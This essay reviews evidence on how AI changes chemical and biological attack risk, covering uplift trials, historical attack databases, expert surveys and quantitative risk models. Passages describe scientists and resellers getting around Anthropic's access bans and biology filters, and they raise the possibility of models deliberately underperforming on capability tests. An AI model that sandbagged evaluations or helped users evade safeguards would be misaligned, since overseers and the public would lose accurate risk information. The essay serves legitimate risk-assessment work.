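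Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the results do not show how novices with AI would compare with experts who also had it.

Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, experts 33% and novices using AI 25%. Participants checked the models' answers and were often unsure what to do when two models disagreed. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. AI users were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

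The study was small, despite its precise figures. Ten people without a science background supplied the answers for six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one coding task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than an average novice would. The paper reports that 89.6% of AI users did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This is worrying, but a count of blocked and answered requests would be stronger evidence than the absence of complaints.

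### How both studies can be right

On a written test, a participant who copies the model's answers gets the model's score. The measured uplift is then mostly the gap between the answers the model can give and those the person could find without it, minus whatever the person loses by using the model badly. Since models outperform experts on several of these benchmarks, a large gain is almost inevitable. In a laboratory, the person also has to act on a correct answer, notice when something goes wrong and get a long series of steps right. The trial counted success only at the end of that series.

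Turner drew this contrast in *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay written shortly after both studies appeared. He treats the studies as complementary and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, fits this conclusion. It found that professional researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

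The difference between mental and manual work does not fully explain where AI helps. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial found participants failing at a step they could have done entirely on a computer, although their models were of roughly the same generation as those in the Scale AI study. Yet the largest gain in the Scale AI study came in a coding task, where participants with AI scored 78% and those without it 17%. The people who did that task could already program, and the task told them exactly what to produce. Novices in the laboratory had to recognise that they faced a computational problem and then describe it well enough for the model to solve. How much a model helps therefore depends partly on whether the user can turn a practical difficulty into a good question, and neither study isolated that ability.

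Neither study tested a novice who plans with AI and has trained staff or machines do the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that researchers have hardly examined this combination. The result of the computer-based study might be the better guide here, as long as the people or institutions doing the work did not notice and refuse.

### Newer models and other kinds of weapon

Both large studies used models from 2025. For 2026 models, the public evidence from human trials consists mainly of small planning exercises, such as Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview and the Beam trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. SecureBio is conducting uplift research.

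Developers have to judge uplift without such trials. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. In its later report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Neither judgement is a measurement of uplift. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes several human and automated evaluations behind the second report, but these mainly concern whether the model can replace or speed up experts, since Anthropic already treats help for less skilled people as established.

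The laboratory trial neither contradicts nor supports such a judgement. It tested older models, and its interval is consistent with a meaningful effect even from those. A developer that relies on knowledge tests and expert opinion therefore has to assume that better advice now leads to better practical work.

There is much less public evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones. Gupta and colleagues framed their comparison with a search engine around CBRN threats in general, but the larger human trials are all in biology. Anthropic's chemical evidence for Mythos Preview came from two experts in defence against chemical weapons, who probed the model and reached much the same qualitative conclusions as the biologists. Two expert opinions can reveal a serious capability, but they don't measure how much better a person would do with the model than without it. The trials discussed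 here provide no figures for radiological or nuclear threats.

### Connecting quick tests to slow trials

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that future evaluations measure five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Separate measurements would have made the laboratory trial easier to interpret, since the researchers who reanalysed it had to work out from notebooks whether people had failed at planning or at execution. They would also show which abilities improve with a new model.

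Comparing results across studies is harder. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group on the subject with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. It warns that people may attribute a difference in results to the models when it comes from how evaluators tested them. One of the group's aims is to separate what a result establishes about capability from what it suggests about risk, a distinction that also concerns Turner.

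Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and two newer models had come out before the trial ended. A benchmark can produce a score on the day a model is released. If researchers knew how benchmark scores relate to people's performance in the laboratory, they could use those scores to estimate what a trial would find. Working out that relationship would take laboratory trials of several generations of models, with similar participants and tasks each time. So far there has been one large trial, and almost all the models it tested belonged to a single generation.

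## The shortage of historical data

Researchers cannot use laboratory trials to measure how many people attempt chemical or biological attacks each year, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Assessors therefore look to the past for a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per year or per attempt. This works well for frequent events such as burglaries and car crashes, but chemical and biological attacks are too rare for this to be enough, so assessors also have to use other kinds of evidence.

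### What the databases record

Binder and Ackerman (2021) wrote in *Pick Your POICN* that most scholarship on CBRN terrorism relied on theorising without data or on a handful of prominent cases. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a later database from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. It contains 593 events between 1990 and mid-2024 that involved non-state groups or individuals, nearly all with an ideological motive. Fewer than half of these events (284) were attacks or attempted attacks. The others were plots that ended earlier, because the police intervened or the plotters gave up.

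The attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. That is about two known deaths per attack, although the death toll is unknown for 28 attacks.

Chemical weapons account for 83.5% of the attacks and biological weapons for only 9.9%, or 28 attacks in about 35 years. Chemical attacks are often part of a war. At least 43% of all the attacks took place amid an active insurgency, and Binder finds that insurgents have used chemical weapons with increasing sophistication but have shown very little interest in biological ones. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. The database has no biological attack or attempt since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin.

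Assessors can therefore use the chemical record to roughly answer narrow questions, such as how often armed groups at war use simple chemical weapons. But the biological record contains no example of a small group deliberately starting an epidemic, which is the outcome that worries assessors most.

Three cases dominate most discussions:

| Attack | Actor | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 (biological) | A religious commune that wanted to influence a local election | 751 people ill, no deaths |
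| Japan, 1994 and 1995 (chemical) | Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy cult with trained scientists | About 20 deaths, thousands of people treated |
| United States, 2001 (biological) | According to the FBI, one scientist at a government biodefence laboratory | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |

The three actors differed widely in their aims, money, skill and access to a laboratory, so an average of them would not describe any of them. The Oregon attack made far more people ill than the 2001 letters, but it happened before START's data begin.

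### Why the record is a poor guide

A few groups can dominate a count this small. Binder identifies three main waves of attacks, by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. The count also spikes in 1998, when the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group. The government reported only two other events in the whole period, so the spike may be due more to its decision to publish than to any change in the danger.

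Differences in reporting also distort where attackers appear to operate. About a third of the individuals in START's separate database of attackers operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Definitions matter as much, because the main database leaves out purely criminal attacks. All twelve individuals whose plots killed five or more people had criminal motives, and together they killed 203 people. An assessor who used only the terrorism data would miss the deadliest attackers who acted on their own behalf.

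The most serious gap is the plots that outsiders don't know about. START uses only public sources, and news of a plot can emerge years later. Its researchers know of 32 abandoned plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have considered a CBRN attack first, but nobody has shown this.

When failed attempts are missing from the data, a risk model underestimates how often people attempt attacks and overestimates how likely each attempt is to succeed. These errors partly cancel if an assessor only wants the number of successful attacks, since most of those become public. They remain a problem for an assessor of AI, who needs to know whether successful attacks are rare because few people try or because most attempts fail, since AI help with technical work would matter much more in the second case.

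It is also hard to tell how much expertise past attacks required, because START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 attackers in its database. Nearly all the events happened before capable AI models existed, so at best they are evidence about the baseline without such models.

### What quiet years can establish

A long period without an attack looks reassuring. A textbook rule shows how little it can prove. Suppose an event has the same probability $p$ every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, statisticians set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

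$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly probability of an event by dividing 3 by the number of years without one. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The bound is about 15% after 20 years without an event and about 6% after 50. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 such years.

Assessors of catastrophic attacks usually argue about probabilities well below these bounds. A hypothetical world with a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year is ten times as dangerous as one with a 0.1% chance. Yet it has a 61% chance of going 50 years without an attack, compared with 95% for the safer world. Fifty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence of the lower risk, because that outcome is about 1.6 times as likely in the safer world.

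START's database, for example, covers about twelve years after the last biological attack that did not use a toxin, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 25% a year for such attacks. Even that bound is on the low side, because the count starts just after an attack and so leaves it out.

The bound is an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate of it. A quiet record is equally compatible with a probability close to zero, so it does not support a claim that the risk is high. The rule also assumes that the probability is constant. If a new AI model makes attacks easier, the quiet years before its release do not limit the probability afterwards.

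### Why cyber estimates are easier to check

Attacks on computers are frequent enough to count. Anterola and colleagues, who model both cyber and biological misuse, cite the 859,532 complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre received in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. They also cite an estimate, based on security spending and surveys of victims in Britain and the United States, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. That is about thirty times the FBI's figure, partly because it covers the whole world and includes unreported losses. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but researchers can repeat the surveys, compare the methods and find out which assumptions make the estimates differ.

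Testers can also rehearse a whole cyberattack on a cyber range, which has no safe equivalent in biology. A cyber range is a simulated network that people can attack without harming anyone. One that Anterola and colleagues use has 32 steps, and testers can measure how far each new AI agent gets.

Cyber estimates are still uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe the inputs to their cyber model as illustrative judgements, and an agent's success on a cyber range does not show that a criminal would succeed against a defended company. Unlike in biology, though, data from incidents and ranges could replace those judgements over time. When Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate.

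### Borrowing from other events

When an event has no precedent, an assessor can start from a reference class, a group of past events that seem similar enough for their frequency to serve as a first estimate. Righetti builds reference classes from other fields for the unprecedented parts of his scenario.

Choosing the class is difficult. Counting all 28 biological attacks in START's data gives a rate of nearly one a year, but leaving out toxins and starting in 2012 gives a rate of zero. Both counts are accurate, and neither is clearly right for attacks with a contagious disease. A class from outside terrorism may contain many more events, but the estimate then depends on how similar those events are to biological attacks, and testing that would require the missing data.

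Righetti warns that experts can reach very different conclusions even with similar models. He cites a sharp disagreement between Bunn and the political scientist John Mueller over nuclear terrorism, and a similar dispute over laboratory accidents. A reference class is still useful because readers can see where a number came from and object to the comparison.

### Asking experts

The other main substitute is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts first answer separately. They then see the group's answers and reasons, without names, and can revise their own over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. But experts may also move towards the middle of the group's answers just because others are there, so agreement in the last round may not mean that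 the group has learned anything.

Organisers can also check whether experts are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A common test uses questions whose answers the organisers already know, and some methods give more weight to experts who do well. For rare attacks, though, the test questions have to be about other subjects. Checking whether events that an expert rates at 0.1% happen one time in a thousand would take thousands of forecasts.

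A diverse panel helps if its members make different mistakes, because averaging their estimates then cancels some of the errors. Specialists who have studied the same few cases may all be wrong in the same direction. Righetti therefore asked six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events, to give their own estimates while reviewing his report. Because they were reviewing it, their estimates are not fully independent of his.

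Forecasters also need a question that events can settle. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in September 2026. Of these, 70% believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This is useful evidence of what those experts think, but the institute did not ask about a specific event or request a probability, so it will be hard to tell later whether they were right.

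### How the Lugar survey fared

An older survey did ask for probabilities with deadlines. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported their estimates of the chance of an attack somewhere in the world:

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
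|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological attack by terrorists | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Lugar added that the combined risk of any such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) could not derive those figures from the averages or medians.

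They also report that none of the attacks had happened by the time they wrote, almost twenty years later. Whether the experts were wrong about chemical attacks, however, depends on what counts as a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities", because the waves of attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State began within the survey's ten years.

Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictions to be poor, but part of their case is too harsh. They count how many experts answered 0%, as if a forecast of 5% were wrong because no attack happened. They also extend the five-year answers over the whole period since 2005, although Lugar asked about ten years at most. On average, the experts thought a decade without a major biological attack was about twice as likely as a decade with one. The combined figure of 70% did worse, but it still left a 30% chance of no attack. The estimates were probably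 too high, but one decade without such attacks cannot show by how much. When Booker and colleagues treat the experts' answers as a starting belief and update it for the lack of attacks, the average five-year estimate for a nuclear attack falls only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

Their criticism of how Lugar collected the answers is stronger. For most types of attack, the answers ranged from 0% to 99% or 100%. The type of attack and the length of time explained only about 8% of the variation, and the rest cannot be explained because the survey recorded few of the experts' reasons. Unusually many answers fell between 50% and 59%, which suggests that many people chose 50%, perhaps because they did not know. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, as if the second five years added no risk. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range and for their reasoning,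 and testing the questions on a few people beforehand.

Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". He wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons and chose experts whose opinions he valued. Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents that cited the survey ignored the warning and took its numbers at face value.

### Expert probabilities in government assessments

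The US government also relied on expert probabilities, in a far more elaborate model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. It used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that divides an accident into a tree of events and gives each branch a probability. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for the branches that represented terrorists' decisions.

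DHS asked the National Academies to review the work. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Its most basic objection was that the model treated attackers' choices as chance events, although attackers adapt to defences. In a draft that DHS quoted, the committee argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on DHS's assessment until DHS had corrected it.

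DHS (2008) disputed almost all of this in a technical reply to the draft. It said that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that it had not affected the results. It answered the main objection by saying that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also criticised the committee's decision tree, which assumed that attackers would maximise damage. DHS argued that even the US government, with years of specialised modelling, could not always predict the consequences of an attack, so terrorists were unlikely to know which attack would do the most damage. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* an attack would do, and DHS said that such data did not exist.

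DHS was right that an attacker with perfect foresight is unrealistic, but its first answer does not fully deal with adaptation. An analyst's probability estimate can account for how terrorists react to today's defences, but someone has to ask the analyst for a new estimate when the government adds a defence. The same applies when a new AI model changes how many people would attempt an attack.

In its defence, DHS also cited a simpler analysis that it had run alongside the main one, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. This suggests that the order of the threats did not depend much on the method, but a ranking can be right even if the probabilities behind it are all too high or too low. DHS also attached a poll in which two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, asked leading figures in their field about the dispute. DHS concluded that using expert probabilities for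 terrorists' decisions was at worst scientifically debatable. The poll is reasonable evidence that the committee had overstated the consensus, although DHS had requested it for its own defence. DHS publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

### What one AI company saw its users do

AI developers' monitoring of their own services provides evidence that earlier assessors lacked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions involved.

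Two of the cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. In the other, a researcher used Claude to plan experiments and analyse data, sending thousands of messages over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical.

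The filters did not stop the other three cases. In one, a customer of a reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The application focused on weakening a virus, so the filter let it through. The last two cases concerned toxins, and both researchers described largely medical aims. One of them asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in official progress reports.

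These cases are direct evidence that scientists with access to laboratories want to use leading AI models for sensitive research, and that some will evade restrictions to do so. They also show where one company's filters worked and where they failed.

They do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. The same research can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and researchers may not know their programme's purpose. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive research. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that evading access controls could be a sign of secrecy or could mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers.

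The cases also do not provide a base rate, because Anthropic chose them from the most notable activity it had found, not at random. It also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for misuse, but the company did not say how many. Its estimates of how much Claude helped are its own judgements, made without a control group. The five cases involve researchers, several of them with links to states, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a novice or a small extremist group would try. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse.

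A company can also see only the activity on its own service. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in the first case, the operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, where Anthropic could not see what happened to them.

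## From test results to expected harm

Laboratory trials, records of past attacks, expert opinion and companies' monitoring each provide evidence about part of the path from an AI model to an attack. To estimate yearly risk, assessors combine this evidence in a risk model of how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much harm a successful attack causes. Righetti has published a figure from such a model for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried a similar approach and concluded that they could not yet defend a figure.

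### What expected harm measures

Expected harm is the average harm per year that a risk model predicts. For one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate it as

$$E[H] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_{\text{success}}$ is the chance that an attempt passes every stage, and $h$ is the average harm from a successful attack. The expected harm that AI adds is the difference between $E[H]$ with and without AI, summed over all types of attack.

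Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make one attempt every ten years, that 5% of attempts succeed and that a success kills 20,000 people. Expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 20,000, or 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 0.15 a year and the success rate to 8%, expected harm rises to 240 deaths a year. The extra attempts alone would have added 50 deaths a year and the higher success rate alone 60. The other 30 arise because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts.

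In this example, almost every year would have no deaths, and about once in 200 years an attack would kill 20,000 people. A hazard that killed 100 people every year would have the same expected harm, but a government might prepare for it quite differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore raises the possibility that decision-makers would rather know how likely the harm is to exceed a given amount.

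Rare catastrophes can also dominate the average. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks killed ten people each and the other killed 100,000, the average would be about 1,010 deaths. Someone who studied a dozen of these attacks would probably see only small ones and estimate the average at ten.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for published weights. The researchers chose these values themselves, so the factor shows where evidence about safeguards would enter the calculation but does not supply it.

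### Six steps

Murray and colleagues set out a procedure for filling in such a model:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with a type of actor, target and attack.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario. It needs the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of passing each stage and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This gives the baseline risk.
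4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how the inputs would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a total with a range of uncertainty.

The second step treats the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could affect the two differently. A better chance of success might attract more people, and faster work might let each of them try more often.

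To check the third step, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data. A biosecurity expert would have less data to check a false number against.

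### Choosing an indicator

A key risk indicator must meet three criteria. It must be unsaturated, so that it still distinguishes between leading models. Researchers must broadly accept it as a valid measure. Its tasks must also resemble what an attacker would have to do at the stage in question.

Uplift trials and red-teaming are more comprehensive than benchmarks, but Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because these are cheap to run and can be repeated on every new model. As a result, the connection between the score and the harm depends much more on judgement.

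Experts supply that judgement one benchmark task at a time. For each task, they imagine an AI model that can solve it reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten, but can't reliably solve anything harder. They then estimate one input of the risk model, such as the chance that a criminal group with access to this AI would pass a given stage. After the experts have done this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the researchers draw a curve through the estimates. When a developer releases a new model, the researchers can use its benchmark score to read an estimate off the curve without convening the panel again.

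The curve is reliable only if a given score always indicates the same broader abilities. Two models can solve the same tasks but differ in how well they help a confused user. Tests can also miss abilities, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed. Every estimate that relies on the tests would then be too low, and Murray and colleagues expect that this could outweigh all the other uncertainties in a risk model.

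### Real and simulated experts

Completing one risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Murray and colleagues therefore also use a language model to simulate experts. They give it detailed profiles of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, have it reason through the same questions in each role, and average the answers. In their cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts estimated AI's effect in only one risk model, and simulated experts estimated it in the rest.

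The simulated experts gave sensible answers in several tests. Their answers reflected which tasks were harder, and they gave attackers better odds when the attackers were more skilled or the defences weaker. Their estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar abilities. Their reasoning and the trend of their answers closely matched those of one of two human groups. But they gave considerably more pessimistic estimates than human experts of how useful a model would be to attackers if it had mastered a benchmark of hacking competitions.

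These tests show consistency, which is a much weaker property than accuracy. Five roles played by one language model draw on the same training, so they may share mistakes that averaging would not remove. In cybersecurity, researchers can eventually compare the results with attack data, but a simulated panel on biological attacks would be harder to check.

### Combining uncertain inputs

Each expert gives a best guess and a range for every input, so the total needs a range too. This can be estimated with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and calculates the total. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would make the range far too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to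 all be extreme in the same direction.

The median, or middle, result of a simulation can differ a lot from the result of multiplying the average inputs. Suppose the number of attempts per year is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The four possible combinations give 0.001, 0.009, 0.009 and 0.081 successful attacks a year. Their average is 0.025, the same as multiplying the two average inputs. The median is 0.009, which is lower because the one high combination raises the average but not the median.

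Murray and colleagues take all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so that a run does not mix one person's optimism about one stage with another's pessimism about the next. They acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about average values, not how much individual attacks vary. They therefore probably underestimate risks that come mostly from rare catastrophes, and they recommend modelling those risks separately. Adding more runs would not correct this underestimate, or a range that the experts set in the wrong place.

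### Righetti's worked case

Righetti has published a detailed calculation of this kind for biology, limited to epidemics caused by a lone attacker or very small group. He estimates the risk if an AI system achieved two specific results in future tests, rather than drawing a curve from benchmark scores. The first is the result of the imagined trial, in which AI enables ten more science graduates in every hundred to complete a difficult laboratory task. The second is an average score of 7 out of 9 for attack plans that graduates write with AI, as rated by judges appointed by the US national security community. In RAND's earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

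His model multiplies six inputs, some of which he estimates separately for people with different levels of education:

| Input | Meaning | His rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | How many people have a given education and enough money | High |
| Laboratory success | What share of them could do the laboratory work | Low |
| Operational success | What share of those could also succeed in real conditions, without being caught | Medium |
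| Radicalisation | What share would make a serious attempt in a given year | Low |
| Escalation | How likely a release is to cause an epidemic | Low |
| Damage | How many people an epidemic would kill | High |

The evidence for these inputs varies a great deal. Righetti estimates the number of actors by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the whole world. He estimates damage from the history of natural epidemics. Laboratory success depends partly on how long people keep trying, which he estimates from forecasts and past terrorist plots. As a rough check, he compares the results with how long ordinary people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. For radicalisation, he combines estimates of how many people hold extreme beliefs and how many act on them.

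Righetti sets the new inputs by combining the two test results with his own assumptions. He raises graduates' laboratory success to match the trial. He also assumes that AI makes people with relevant PhDs twice as likely to succeed, and graduates and people without science degrees twice as likely to try. He leaves operational success unchanged, even though the scenario includes help with planning. He expects the people who newly pass the laboratory stage to be less able on average than those who could pass it before, which would roughly cancel out the help.

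With these assumptions, the simulation gives the following results. The brackets hold 90% ranges for Righetti and the reviewers' median low and high estimates:

| | Baseline | With both AI abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
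| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti's central figures are medians from 100,000 simulated runs, so multiplying his central inputs may not give the same results. All the figures describe the risk before anyone adds protections in response.

Righetti estimates that AI increases the risk by about one percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. That range excludes zero, even though the baseline range overlaps with the range for the AI scenario. Those two ranges are wide largely because they share the same uncertain inputs. If more people want to cause an epidemic than Righetti thinks, for example, the risk is higher in both cases.

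In his model, the number of people capable of the laboratory and operational work rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. Counting only capable people would therefore have overstated the increase in risk.

### What drives the result

Righetti attributes the wide ranges mainly to uncertainty about how many specialists would attempt an attack and how severe the worst epidemics would be. A laboratory trial measures neither, so even a perfect one would leave his estimate of the total risk very uncertain, although it would improve the estimate of how much AI changes that risk.

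His results also depend heavily on whether inputs rise together. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the rate of attempts, to one person in a million each year. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000. AI's effect on people's willingness to try is thus as important as its effect on their ability, but there is much less evidence about willingness.

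The eleven reviewers disagreed most where the evidence was weakest. Righetti chose the six experts partly for their different views. They included Kathleen Vogel, who had criticised intelligence analysts for neglecting practical know-how. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The groups' typical ranges also widened through the calculation, from a factor of about ten for the number of actors to about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and about a thousand for expected deaths.

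Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to become extremists, and two argued the opposite. The typical superforecaster put the radicalisation rate for graduates about three times as high as Righetti did. Three reviewers thought that raising the rate at all in the AI scenario was too speculative. Both groups thought an attack by a specialist was more likely to start an epidemic than one by a beginner, whereas Righetti used the same probability for everyone. Five reviewers questioned whether operational success was a useful input.

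The reviewers had seen Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so the close match between his medians and theirs is weaker support than it looks. Medians can also hide inconsistencies. Among the six experts alone, the median chance of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Righetti took the median of each answer separately, so the two results need not describe any one expert's view.

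### Asking forecasters directly

A larger survey asked for the risk itself, without first showing respondents anyone else's estimate. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

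These figures are close to Righetti's, but they are for a different event. The survey counted only epidemics that killed at least ten times his minimum death toll, which should lower its figures, but it also included laboratory accidents and attackers of every kind, which should raise them. Righetti suspects that accidents explain part of the difference between his baseline and the survey's. The two sources are also not fully independent, because he used other answers from the same survey to estimate some of his inputs, although he did not know its overall result.

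A later survey tested whether such forecasters understand what AI can do for novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Most expected AI to help far more than it did. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. If subject experts also overestimate AI's help at other stages, risk models that rely on their forecasts will produce estimates that are too high. But this was a single trial of mid-2025 models, and the groups were small.

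Learning the results changed the forecasters' views of the overall risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is reasonable if they thought novices accounted for little of the risk, or if they had not been confident of their original predictions.

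Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a more worrying trial would mean. If newer models raised novices' success in the laboratory from 5% to 25%, the median forecast for an outbreak would be 0.7%, about twice as high as before. The forecast may have risen much less than the fivefold gain in success partly because the question again included accidents, which novices' skills would hardly affect. The question also left out the help with planning that Righetti's scenario adds.

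### Why another team gave no number

Anterola and colleagues could not complete Murray and colleagues' six steps for biology because they found no indicator that was unsaturated, widely validated and relevant to the whole pathway. The Virology Capabilities Test still had room for higher scores, and several companies use it, but it covers mainly one stage. A set of long written questions that OpenAI uses had become too easy. Anthropic's trials with biologists come closest to covering the whole pathway, but no other company runs them. For cyberattacks, a simulated network did meet all three criteria.

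The expert estimates were incomplete too. Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that covered the whole pathway, gave a probability for each stage, compared it with an explicit baseline and had support from more than one company. Some exercises met some of these criteria. RAND's study, for example, had a baseline but scored whole plans rather than individual stages.

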